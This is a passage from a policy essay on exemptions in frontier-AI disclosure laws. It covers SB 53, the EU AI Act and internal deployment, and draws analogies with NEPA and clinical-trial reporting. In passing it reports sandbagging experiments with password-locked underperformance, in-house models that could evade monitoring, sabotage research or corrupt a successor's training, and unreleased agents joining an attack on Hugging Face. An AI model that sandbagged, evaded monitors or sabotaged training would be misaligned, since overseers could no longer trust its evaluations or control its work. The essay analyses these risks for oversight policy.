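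None of this is evidence that AI companies behave this way. The Act was still new when Yew and colleagues wrote, and they found little documented avoision under it. They mostly reason from what a profit-seeking company could do and from older examples under other laws, such as Japan's use of a research exemption to keep hunting whales. They also accept that courts may interpret the Act in ways that close some of these routes.

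Their account of the motive fits small companies better than frontier developers. They cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems. Larkfield, with $2 billion in revenue, would be unlikely to redesign a launch to save that much, but it might do so to avoid disclosing for six months that L1 can take over a company network.

### Research and open source in name only

Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts models and systems that serve the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Yew and colleagues point out that this exemption doesn't clearly rule out commercial research. Larkfield could train L1 in a research division, let its scientists publish a few papers that nobody else can reproduce, and stay outside the whole Act. It could then patent the results, keep the best researchers away from competitors, and give up the exemption once it was ready to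 sell.

Research could also move into products without anyone formally deciding to move it. The same team often does both research and product development, and datasets collected for research have ended up in commercial models. A company that benefits from this has little reason to check for it.

Pistillo's narrow reading of "sole purpose" would stop most of this, and a regulator who saw Larkfield's budget would have trouble believing that the company paid for a frontier training run purely for scientific research. Budgets, product plans and code repositories would show that the claim is false, but the regulator has to know about L1 before asking for them. The route is of little use in California, which has no general research exemption.

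Falsely calling a model open source is an even weaker way to avoid disclosure. Yew and colleagues worry that the Act doesn't define a "free and open-source" licence. A company could therefore attach restrictive terms, make people apply for access, or publish a model so expensive to run that hardly anyone can use it. The Commission's conditions for such a licence already rule out the restrictive terms. The open-source exemption also wouldn't help Larkfield with L1, because L1 is a systemic-risk model. Larkfield would first have to get below the computing threshold, perhaps by training a smaller model to imitate L1, and it would then avoid disclosure mostly because of the threshold. Outsiders can also easily expose a false claim by reading the licence and trying to download the model.

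### A customer release called a test

California's exception for testers also covers access whose "primary purpose" is developing the model. Larkfield could give L1 to forty companies, call it a preview, and collect several months of revenue before publishing anything. Its lawyers would have a superficially plausible argument that this qualifies, because every customer helps develop a model in some sense, as the developer sees where the model fails and trains the next version accordingly.

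That argument should fail because of the word "primary". Otherwise, general release would also be exempt, since ordinary customers provide the same kind of feedback. The best evidence would be the contracts, invoices and request logs. A developer normally pays its testers or gives them free access, whereas customers pay the developer. If the logs show that the forty companies used 98% of their requests for their own work, calling the deployment a "preview" does not make it exempt.

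The best-known limited releases of 2026 don't fit this pattern. Anthropic called its partner release of Claude Mythos a preview but published a system card. In November OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which searches software for weaknesses and works out how to attack them. It also announced that it rated the model "Critical" in cybersecurity, up from "High" for the previous version, as reported in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. A rating reveals much less than the tests behind it, but OpenAI would not have announced one if it had wanted the release to go unnoticed.

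### Outputs without the model

Larkfield's flaw-finding service for banks relies on the phrase "make available to a third party" in the definition of "deploy". The banks receive lists of flaws but do not use L1 themselves, so Larkfield can earn money from L1's abilities without having to publish a report. It can also run the version without safeguards, because only its own staff type the requests.

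California could respond that a bank is using L1 through a go-between if it sends in its code and gets back whatever L1 found. This argument is fairly convincing if Larkfield's engineers only forward the results, but much less so if they check them, discard the false alarms and write the fixes themselves. The text doesn't define the line between these cases. The arrangement would probably be discovered anyway, because twelve banks would know what they were buying.

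A law that treated every delivery of outputs as deployment could delay security fixes. According to CNA, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. OpenAI also sent the maintainers of the Linux operating system 304 critical findings, along with proposed patches. Under such a law, a developer might have to hold back findings like these until it had finished a report. A narrower rule could avoid this by covering only outputs that a customer orders and pays for.

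### Many small updates

A developer owes California a new report only for a "new" or "substantially modified" model, and the developer explains in its own framework when a modification is substantial. Kwon and Casper add that the EU also lets the provider judge which changes in a model's capabilities are material enough for a reassessment.

Even a sensible-looking rule can fail if it compares each version only with the one before. Suppose Larkfield's framework treats an update as substantial when L1's success rate in a simulated network attack rises by at least 10% relative to the previous version (all the numbers here are invented). L1 starts at 20%, and each monthly update raises the rate by 9%. After twelve updates the rate is

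20% × 1.09¹² ≈ 56%

and none of the updates required a report. If the framework instead compared each update with the last version that had a report, the second update would already be substantial, because 1.09² is about 1.19. California could close much of this route by requiring that comparison.

Larkfield could also improve L1 without training it. Yew and colleagues give the example of a company that steers a model with written instructions instead of further training, so that the company can deny having substantially modified the system even if the effect is the same. Giving L1 better tools or more computing time per answer would work similarly.

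If the model is on sale, customers can expose a developer's use of this route by running the same test on every version and comparing the scores. This works less well for dangerous abilities, because the safeguards on the public version interfere with the tests.

In Europe, a company could choose its benchmarks selectively to claim the Code of Practice's lighter treatment for "similarly safe or safer" models. Yew and colleagues call this "benchmark shopping". They also mention "sandbagging", or training a model to do badly on a test on purpose, and cite an experiment in which researchers made GPT-4 and Claude underperform unless the prompt contained a password. A company that sent such scores to the AI Office would be misleading it, which looks like plain evasion and so fails the first of Yew and colleagues' tests.

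### Two releases without reports in 2025

The closest available evidence of developers using these routes starts before SB 53 took effect. In early 2025 no American law required safety reports, but the leading developers had made voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In the White House commitments, they promised reports on significant new public releases more powerful than the existing frontier.

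Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card, the short document it uses to describe a model's abilities and tests. It said the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow once the model was generally available. Developers could pay for heavier use by early April, about two weeks before the card came out. A group of British politicians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was keeping them.

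Google's behaviour looks a lot like avoision, though it involved a promise rather than a law. The White House text set no clear deadline, so a late model card arguably complied with its wording, but a safety report is most useful before millions of people start using the model. The excuse would probably fail under SB 53, because the report is due by the time of deployment and evaluation is hardly the main purpose of a release to the general public. In November 2025 Google published a model card and a separate safety-framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, even though it also called that release a preview.

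OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was "not a frontier model". This was a better excuse than Google's because OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models, so GPT-4.1 arguably fell outside the White House commitment. The following month, OpenAI published some of the model's safety results on a web page.

In California today, a developer's opinion about which models are at the frontier wouldn't matter, because the law defines them by the amount of computation used in training. This fixed threshold settles what "frontier" means, but outsiders have to rely on a number that only the developer knows. OpenAI never published that number for GPT-4.1.

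### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

OpenAI's publication of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 is the clearest real case of a developer publishing a model's outputs without releasing the model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came out of an evaluation, and OpenAI is working to release the model but has given no date. OpenAI has since withdrawn three manuscripts that had no computer-checked proofs, which leaves 719, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*.

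OpenAI also published summaries of some of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computing it used. It did not disclose the model's name, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An advisory group of mathematicians had recommended including the prompts and computing costs, but OpenAI left out the prompts and the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland responded that people should treat claims about how the model solved the problems as unverified until others can replicate them with the model itself.

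The publication doesn't seem to meet SB 53's definition of "deploy", because readers can't use or modify the model. The manuscripts' open licence lets anyone copy the proofs, but not the model that wrote them. On the known facts, OpenAI owed no transparency report. If the model is above the computing threshold, OpenAI should still have sent California confidential summaries of any assessments of the risks from using the model internally.

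OpenAI doesn't need the exception for testers here, although it describes the work as evaluation. The same is true of the earlier proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which resolves a $1 million prize question about fluid motion. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's account of how it heard rumours that others had solved two prize problems and then "launched an effort to evaluate" its model on all the open ones. The agents had an answer after about 88 hours. The effort was both an evaluation and an attempt to win a famous race. If OpenAI had given outside mathematicians access on the same terms, someone would have had to decide which purpose was primary.

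The October publication probably doesn't count as avoision. It meets two of the three tests, since OpenAI kept to the letter of the law and gained much publicity. But a proof about prime numbers creates very little catastrophic risk, and California's lawmakers chose to keep reports on in-house models confidential. The best counterargument is that the public now knows a much stronger model exists, but only OpenAI and perhaps a few state officials know how it performs in tests of cyberattacks or biological weapons.

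OpenAI's earlier publications suggest that the practice tends to delay a report rather than avoid it. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026), published in February, describes an internal model's attempts at ten research problems. In August, OpenAI published ten results from GPT-6 Astra about a month before it began to roll out that model. A report is due when customers get access. A month's delay does little harm, but SB 53 sets no limit, so a developer could publish a model's results for years before a report is due.

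### Complaints under SB 53

The most prominent complaint under SB 53 concerns the law's requirement that large developers follow their own frameworks, not an exemption. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project claimed that the company hadn't put them in place.

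OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the system card. It also admitted that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world in tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, found no ambiguity in the documents.

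OpenAI may have always intended this reading. But a developer that clarifies its own rule in a document published with the model is choosing the rule as it applies it. SB 53 offers a cleaner process, letting a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and California has announced no penalty. SB 53 gives private parties no right to sue over noncompliance, as the National Law Review explains, so The Midas Project has to persuade the attorney general, Rob Bonta, to act. According to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), Bonta was expanding his office's expertise that month through a new AI oversight programme, but he singled out harms from chatbots that have sexual conversations with young people or tell them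 how to commit suicide. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover those harms.

A coalition of 15 states has since demanded transparency from OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face in July. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards. But most of the agents were copies of an in-house model, which California's definition of "deploy" covers only if an outsider gets access. The coalition presented its demand as a response to a security breach, not as a claim under SB 53.

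The system card OpenAI published for its model probably helped the Midas Project make its complaint, because the group could compare the card with OpenAI's framework and point to a mismatch. When a developer relies on an exemption, there is no system card to compare, so the lack of complaints about exemptions is very weak evidence that developers use them honestly.

### How the cases sort

None of these cases is proven evasion.

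| Case | Classification | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Disputed, as a breach of voluntary commitments. No disclosure law applied | Records showing why Google held back the card |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Lawful non-disclosure | Nothing as to the law. Evidence of a dangerous ability that stronger models lacked would undermine the excuse |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Disputed, over promised safeguards and not an exemption | A ruling on what OpenAI's framework required |
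| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Disputed, over security and not an exemption | Proof that OpenAI owed California a report and failed to file it |
| Mathematics manuscripts, October 2026 | Lawful non-disclosure | Proof that outsiders had used the model for their own work |

### The reply that developers publish more than they must

Developers can reply that these worries are largely theoretical, because they often publish more than any law requires. Some of the usual examples are weaker evidence of this than they seem. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview may go well beyond the required summaries, but Anthropic had to publish something, because California counts giving a model to partners for their own work as deployment, and a large developer must publish a report on a model it deploys.

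OpenAI has published a snapshot of how much its agents contribute to its own research, although it calls the measurements preliminary. It also disclosed the unflattering fact that it had paused some of its research workloads. It wants such disclosures to become normal, and argues that it and its competitors should be required to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI. OpenAI would be unlikely to ask for this requirement if it were trying to hide its in-house models.

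A developer that publishes voluntarily still chooses what to publish and when. A figure for how much research its agents do can't replace test results on whether they could attack a company network. OpenAI released hundreds of proofs from its mathematics model but not the prompts, which would have helped others check its claims. Voluntary publication is also easiest to give up when the results are bad, which is when the public most needs them.

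A count of frontier releases with and without a safety report at launch would be much better evidence than a handful of examples, but there doesn't seem to be a reliable one. The 2025 cases can't replace it, since they became well known because a document was missing, while ordinary launches with a report attracted no attention. Even a complete count would leave out unreleased models, which so far include the one that wrote the manuscripts.

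## Should models used only inside the developer be exempt?

The exemption for internal use matters most, because a developer's most capable model may be one it hasn't released. Larkfield could use L1 for two years to write software and design L1's successor without publishing any test results. Officials in California would get only confidential summaries, and those in the EU might get less.

### The case for exempting internal use

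There is a good argument for exempting L1 if the concern is misuse by customers. Nobody outside Larkfield can use L1, so no customer needs a safety report to decide whether and how to use it, and no outside criminal can ask it for help with a weapon. Larkfield also knows who L1's users are and can cut any of them off. But a model can also harm people who never use it. In July 2026, copies of an unreleased OpenAI model took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which was not using the model.

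In-house models also change too often for a report to stay accurate. Kwon and Casper explain that a company without outside users has little need for scheduled releases or stable versions, so it can retrain a model on its own data, or connect it to other systems, at any time. If Larkfield updated L1 every day, a report every 90 days would describe one version in 90. Such frequent changes are a good reason not to copy the rules for product launches, but a weaker reason to require nothing, since most of what matters about L1, such as whether it may start training runs without permission, won't change daily.

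The objection about secrets is harder to answer. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue for more disclosure in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* but accept much of this objection. A developer that described how its in-house model relates to its products could alert rivals to a new training run well before release. Details of how it monitors the model could help a thief get past the monitoring, or help the model do so if it were pursuing its own goals.

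Publication could also cause harm unrelated to theft. If Larkfield announced that it had moved half its computing power to in-house research, its competitors might feel forced to do the same. And a company that has to publish whatever it finds may search less thoroughly for problems. Both are reasons to keep some details from the public, but a developer could still give them to a regulator.

### The case against

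An in-house model can be more dangerous than the same model sold to customers. Kwon and Casper point to its missing safeguards, its wider permissions, and how much control employees have over it. Customers use a model through a limited interface, but an employee may be able to rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to new tools. One employee could therefore make it do something harmful, either deliberately or through a badly written instruction.

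In-house models can also call one another with little human supervision, and a group of models may behave in ways that testing each one wouldn't reveal. Larkfield's report on the version of L1 it sells would therefore be a poor guide to the systems its engineers run.

Kwon and Casper's best argument is that in-house models shape later products, so a problem with an in-house model can become a problem for everyone who uses a product it helped build. Charnock and colleagues describe how a misaligned or compromised model could cause such problems by distorting safety research, inserting vulnerabilities into code, or corrupting its successor's training data. Customers would get a transparency report on the product, but the report would not have to mention that an in-house model wrote most of the training code.

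Some invented numbers show why human review matters here. Suppose L1 makes 1,000 changes to L2's training code in a month, five of them contain a serious flaw, and engineers check a random 20% of all changes. The chance that they check none of the five is about

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

If they checked 60%, it would be about 1%. Even this is true only if the engineers recognise a flaw when they see one. An outsider who knew nothing else about L1 would learn a lot from that percentage, but American laws don't require Larkfield to publish it.

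### How much research models already do

This argument gets stronger as developers hand more of their research to models. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's own report that its staff got, on average, four times as much done with Claude Mythos Preview as without it. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's research advances four times as fast, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run.

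Anthropic used Mythos Preview widely in-house during the later stages of its development. Before doing so, it set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developer intends. Anthropic deserves some credit, since no American law required a test at that point. But 24 hours is very little time to examine a model that will help with a large part of the company's work.

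Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now seems to want much longer delays. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) summarises an outline of possible legislation that he published on November 30, 2026. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before they trained it or deployed it internally. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.

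A developer that had to assess L1 before using it would have results to report. Amodei's outline therefore weakens the claim that in-house models change too fast for anyone to assess. It doesn't affect the objection about secrets, because a company can assess a model without publishing the results.

### The incidents of 2026

SB 53 required no public report on the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face. An earlier report on the model's abilities would probably not have helped Hugging Face much, because a company can't work out which of its weaknesses to fix just from reading that an unreleased model is good at cyberattacks.

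A report on OpenAI's safeguards might have been more useful. If OpenAI had described in June how it isolated its cyber tests from the internet, an outside expert might have spotted a gap and asked about it. This is speculative, and companies also have good reason to keep such details from the public. The description would have been most useful to an evaluator who could test the isolation.

A law that used Kwon and Casper's definition of internal deployment could fail to cover a model that is still being tested, because the model doesn't yet do useful work for the company. OpenAI's model was still being tested during the attack.

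Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. Those organisations needed a quick warning so that they could repair their systems. A general report on the models would have been a poor substitute, whether or not Anthropic had released the models.

The same is true of a smaller case reported in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. A summary of catastrophic risks would not have helped the officials who received them, because the incident was far from catastrophic. The applications also seem too minor to count as a critical safety incident under SB 53.

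Jay Clayton, who heads the federal government's Super Intelligence Force, cited the visa case as one reason the task force is considering mandatory incident reports. Its recommendations are due in early February 2027.

The best evidence for the exemption is that OpenAI paused its internal deployment of a long-horizon model, which can work on its own for long periods. A company can stop using its own model immediately, without recalling anything from customers, and OpenAI did not need public reporting to make it stop. But other developers with similar models could have learned from an earlier account of the problem. They found out only when OpenAI chose to tell them, and another company might not have disclosed it.

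The incidents support fast incident reports and outside inspection of safeguards more than they support publishing the test results of every in-house model. They are also a biased sample, because the public hears about an in-house model mostly when it affects someone outside the company. If L1 subtly damaged L2's training, there would be no victim to complain, and perhaps nobody would notice until L2 was on sale.

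### What Charnock and colleagues would have developers disclose

Charnock and colleagues want reports on any model that its developer uses for "privileged tasks", regardless of who else has access to it. These tasks include AI research, generating training data, running evaluations, and maintaining the systems on which the company builds and runs its models. This would cover L1 when it writes L2's training code, even if Larkfield also sells L1 to the public. An exemption for models used *only* inside the developer looks less important under this definition, because a model on general sale can do the same risky work in-house and its transparency report may not mention that work.

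They sort the information into four categories.

| Category | What to disclose | Main benefit | Main risk | What suits confidential reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model relates to public models, its scores on tests of AI research skills, and its share of the computing used to run models in-house | Outsiders can notice a jump in ability | Rivals learn about strategy and may speed up their own research | Detailed use of computing power and, for a short time, the model's relation to public ones |
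| Usage | The kinds of task, how long the model works without human steering, and how many training changes an expert reviews | Outsiders can judge how far an accident could spread | Rivals learn about workflows, and the company may attract criticism | The exact processes in which the model works, and how much autonomy it has there |
| Safety mitigations | The safeguards, how the company stress-tested them, and scores on tests of misalignment | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers or the model itself may evade the safeguards | How particular monitoring systems work |
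| Governance | Banned uses, who has access, how staff can raise concerns, and how often the company reviews its rules | Outsiders can see whether the company is prepared for trouble | The company may look bad, or rivals may use its weak rules to excuse their own | Which employees have access, and the details of audits |

Since a company may not want to report all of this, Charnock and colleagues pick four items to start with:

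- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how the in-house model's abilities differ from those of public models
- which safeguards are in place
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

The last item is probably the most useful, because it is a number that an auditor could compare with the company's records, whereas Larkfield could answer the question about safeguards with generalities. The second item would be the most newsworthy, but it is also riskier than Charnock and colleagues suggest. If Larkfield said publicly that L1 is far better at cyberattacks than any product on the market, thieves would learn that L1 is worth stealing. Developers sometimes accept this risk, though, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

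Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report to an extra section in system cards, because a developer that releases nothing publishes no system card. They propose a new report after every significant change in how a developer uses its in-house models, and at least every 90 days. They have not settled what counts as significant. One option, from Delaney and colleagues, is to require a new report when a change undermines the developer's previous argument that the model is safe. If little has changed, a short report can mostly reaffirm the last one.

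This answers the objection that models change daily fairly well. Larkfield could retrain L1 every night without filing anything new, but would have to report within the quarter if it let L1 start training runs without approval. Larkfield's staff would still decide whether a change was significant, much as they decide whether a product update is "substantial".

Charnock and colleagues did not measure what this would cost. They expect most of the expense to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its in-house models, and expect later reports to reuse existing material. That seems plausible for a large developer. A company without an inventory of the models working on its most sensitive systems should probably make one even if it doesn't have to report on them.

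### The proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that major developers disclose whether, and how extensively, they use their own AI to develop new models (PYMNTS, *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors*, 2026). The proposal is meant to give federal officials a closer look at this work. It came out while Clayton's task force was shaping the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

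ARI had already published a detailed version of the idea in August, a blueprint for a federal law called *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). The October proposal may differ from it in the details. The blueprint counts internal use as deployment. It would apply to developers that have trained or started to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

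These developers would report every quarter on how far they had automated their AI research, and would file an extra report within four business days of discovering a material change. Suppose Larkfield lets L1 design experiments without supervision from the first week of April, and this counts as a material change. Federal officials would hear about it within days, while California officials might not hear until July under the state's normal schedule.

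ARI wants the reports to rely on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work. A developer could add its own estimate of how many hours human researchers would have needed for the same work, but only as a supplement. This is sensible because computing leaves records, while an estimate of saved hours depends heavily on who makes it.

The developer would also have to report whether its human oversight is meaningful. ARI's conditions include whether people step in before the model's work goes further, and whether they have enough time and information to assess it. An engineer who approves 2,000 of L1's changes in a day would fail this test, although Larkfield could truthfully report that a human had approved them all.

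ARI models its filings on the quarterly and special reports that companies listed on American stock exchanges send to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anyone can read those reports, but ARI's filings would be confidential. Developers would have to publish summaries only of the parts on safety, evaluation and oversight, and the government would publish aggregated reports about the whole industry.

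ARI counts internal use as deployment but keeps the exemption from publishing test results. A developer would have to publish a model's evaluations when it released the model to the public. Government examiners could test a model that stayed in-house and check whether the developer followed its safety framework, but nobody would have to publish the full results. Like California, ARI would leave most oversight of in-house models to officials rather than the public, but its officials would have far more power to check what they receive than California's have.

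### Do confidential summaries solve the problem?

Confidential summaries deal well with the objection about rivals, because a competitor can't copy Larkfield's research plans from a document it never sees. They are less effective against theft, because an office that holds sensitive summaries from every leading developer is an attractive target. ARI would require security controls that match how sensitive the filings are, and states would need such controls too if they asked for more detail.

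Confidentiality may also make developers more candid. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies will be less averse to a review if its findings stay private, but admit that a developer may still fear what regulators will think of its practices. Although this fear is a drawback for developers, creating it is part of the reason for having a regulator.

The bigger weakness is that officials have to trust what they read. From Larkfield's summary alone, a California official could not tell:

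- whether Larkfield had left out another in-house model
- whether its testers had tried hard to bring out L1's dangerous abilities
- whether they had tested the version that engineers use, with few safeguards
- whether the people who approved L1's code had read it

Charnock and colleagues accept that a report's contents may be hard to verify, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead. They argue that a company's published framework creates a written record that others can use against it if its claims turn out to be false. This is too optimistic. The framework records what Larkfield promised, but the evidence of what it did stays inside the company. A false summary is risky for Larkfield only if someone can compare it with that evidence.

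Outside access would help more than longer summaries. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic's staff had not found. Even an honest summary would have left these out. In May 2026, METR also published the first risk assessment to cover in-house models at several companies, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable ones.

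Both projects relied on the companies' consent. A developer with something to hide can refuse, and one that agrees can limit what the evaluators see. Under Amodei's outline, independent evaluators would work inside companies with "employee-like access", and ARI would let a regulator examine a developer's internal records when a filing looked doubtful. Either would let an outsider check whether Larkfield's engineers really read L1's code.

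The government would also have to pay for people who can do this work. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. IFP also wants Congress to require developers to disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research.

California is right to exempt in-house models from a full public report. Such a report would go out of date quickly, and its most useful details would often be the most dangerous to publish. The case for telling the public nothing is much weaker. Larkfield could publish a page every quarter listing its main safeguards and the share of L1's training changes that a human had reviewed, and rivals would learn little from it. Larkfield could also give officials the detailed test results, including how L1 differs from its products, and let evaluators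 check those results on Larkfield's own systems.

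## What happened when other disclosure laws exempted fixed categories?

Disclosure laws for frontier AI are too new for anyone to have measured how their exemptions work in practice. Other disclosure laws have had fixed exemptions for longer, and researchers and government auditors have studied some of the results.

| Law | What it makes public | What is exempt | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Environmental Policy Act (US, 1970) | Likely environmental effects of federal projects and permits | Listed types of action that normally do little harm | The federal agency responsible for the project or permit |
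| FDA Amendments Act (US, 2007) | Results of clinical trials | The earliest trials of drugs and devices | The trial's sponsor, with an official checklist |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Section 404 (US, 2002) | Whether a company's financial controls work | Companies below a certain market value | The company, from its share price |
| Local Law 144 (New York City, in force since 2023) | Audits of hiring software for race and sex bias | Software with too little influence on the decision | The employer |

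When a report is missing, either an exemption applied or somebody broke the law. Lawmakers should redraw the exemption if it covers too much, but that won't help if people are ignoring the law, in which case the money should go to enforcement. The evidence from these four laws is mixed.

### Environmental review and the Macondo well

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) makes US federal agencies study the environmental effects of what they build, fund or permit. The most detailed study is an environmental impact statement, and a shorter one is an environmental assessment. An agency can skip both if the action falls under a categorical exclusion. According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies wrote most of these exclusions themselves after examining their existing activities.

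Nobody knows exactly how many reviews are exclusions. GAO's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), a study by Congress's auditors, found no readily available government-wide data on most reviews. The usual figure of about 95%, which GAO repeats, is an estimate by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the act. The share also varies by agency. The Forest Service estimated that about three-fourths of its 14,574 reviews from 2008 to 2012 were exclusions, according to the House Natural Resources Committee Democrats.

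Excluding 95% of actions isn't evidence of abuse, though it may sound as if the law hardly applies. An agency that repaints a thousand sheds and builds one dam should exclude 99.9% of its actions. The important question is whether agencies ever exclude projects like the dam.

NEPA practice guards against this with a review for "extraordinary circumstances". Before an Interior Department agency applies an exclusion, it must check the proposal against a list of warning signs, such as significant effects on public health or highly uncertain environmental risks. According to the Department of the Interior, if the proposal shows any of them, the agency must prepare an assessment or an impact statement. For a private project such as an oil well, a government official makes this decision, not the company.

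This safeguard did not prevent the best-known mistake. In April 2009 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which then regulated offshore drilling, approved BP's exploration plan for the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico under a categorical exclusion. A year later the rig drilling the well exploded and sank in 4,992 feet of water, killing eleven crew members, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010).

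The Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill* counts two full environmental impact statements and one environmental assessment that covered the well at earlier stages. But those dealt with drilling more generally, and the exploration plan was the first step at which anyone would actually drill. MMS relied on the earlier studies for this step, a practice known as tiering. Under tiering, an exclusion carries forward any mistake in the earlier studies, such as an underestimate of the risk of a blowout, because nobody has to check them again.

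MMS seems to have followed its own procedure, so this was a failure of the exemption rather than of enforcement. The exclusion dated from the 1980s, according to BOEM, the bureau that now manages offshore energy. Under the department's manual, it did not apply to plans in "relatively untested deep water", among other exceptions. By 2009 companies had drilled at such depths for years, so an official could regard nearly 5,000 feet as routine. The deep-water exception had therefore narrowed, although a deep blowout would do no less damage than before.

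A longer review might not have prevented the explosion. The explosion happened a year after the approval, while the crew was temporarily abandoning the well, and an environmental study has little influence on engineering decisions at that stage. A longer review could more plausibly have improved preparations for a large spill.

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Interior Department restricted the use of categorical exclusions from environmental review for offshore drilling. Oil & Gas Journal's *DOI curbs use of CXs offshore in wake of CEQ report* reports that the White House council also recommended careful reviews of individual deepwater exploration plans, with site-specific information where appropriate. An exclusion from the 1980s had stayed in use until 2010, which is a good argument for adding "deploy" to the definitions California reviews each year.

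Congress wrote categorical exclusions into NEPA itself in 2023, and in 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the regulations that had applied to all agencies. Each agency now follows its own procedures, and no common regulation requires every agency to have a list of extraordinary circumstances. The Interior Department appears to have kept its list.

### Clinical trials and the official checklist

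The FDA Amendments Act requires the sponsor of a covered trial to post its results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. It exempts small feasibility studies of medical devices and phase 1 drug trials, which usually give a new drug to a few people to find a safe dose.

The register publishes a checklist that reduces the decision to four questions:

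- Does the trial assign people to a treatment, instead of only observing them?
- Does it have a link to the United States, such as an American site?
- Does it study a drug, biological product or device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates?
- Is it something other than a phase 1 drug trial or a device feasibility study?

If all four answers are yes, the sponsor has to report. Under the checklist, a trial that combines phases 1 and 2 doesn't count as phase 1. None of the four questions is about the sponsor's primary purpose.

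Most of the answers that determine whether a trial is exempt appear in its public entry, so an outsider can work out which trials are exempt without asking the sponsor. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) used monthly copies of the register from March 2018 to September 2019 to identify 4,209 trials that owed results. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%). InSight+ notes that the figure rose to 64% when late reports were included, so more than a third had reported nothing.

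These missing results are breaches, because DeVito and colleagues had removed the exempt trials from the count. They call compliance "poor, and not improving", and think a lack of enforcement is the likely reason. A clearer exemption would have changed little, since the existing one was clear enough for three researchers to apply to the whole register.

Universities, hospitals and governments broke the rule on reporting trial results more often than industry did, and results from trials sponsored by the US government were the least likely to be reported on time, according to Cardiac Interventions Today (2020). A company that runs many trials probably has staff to file results, while a university professor may have nobody. That is a reason to expect large AI developers to file more reliably, but it is not evidence of how candid their reports would be.

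The FDA has since started enforcement, but it didn't send its first formal notice of noncompliance until 2021, fourteen years after Congress passed the law. DeVito and colleagues set up an online tracker that names the sponsors with overdue results.

The study can't show whether the phase 1 exemption is a good idea. If a drug injures volunteers in phase 1 and the company abandons it, the law may never require the company to disclose the results, and another company could test a similar compound without knowing about the injuries. Outsiders likewise learn little about an in-house AI model. But a drug company has to run later, reportable trials before it can sell most drugs, while an AI developer can get much of a model's value without ever releasing it.

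### Companies that stayed small

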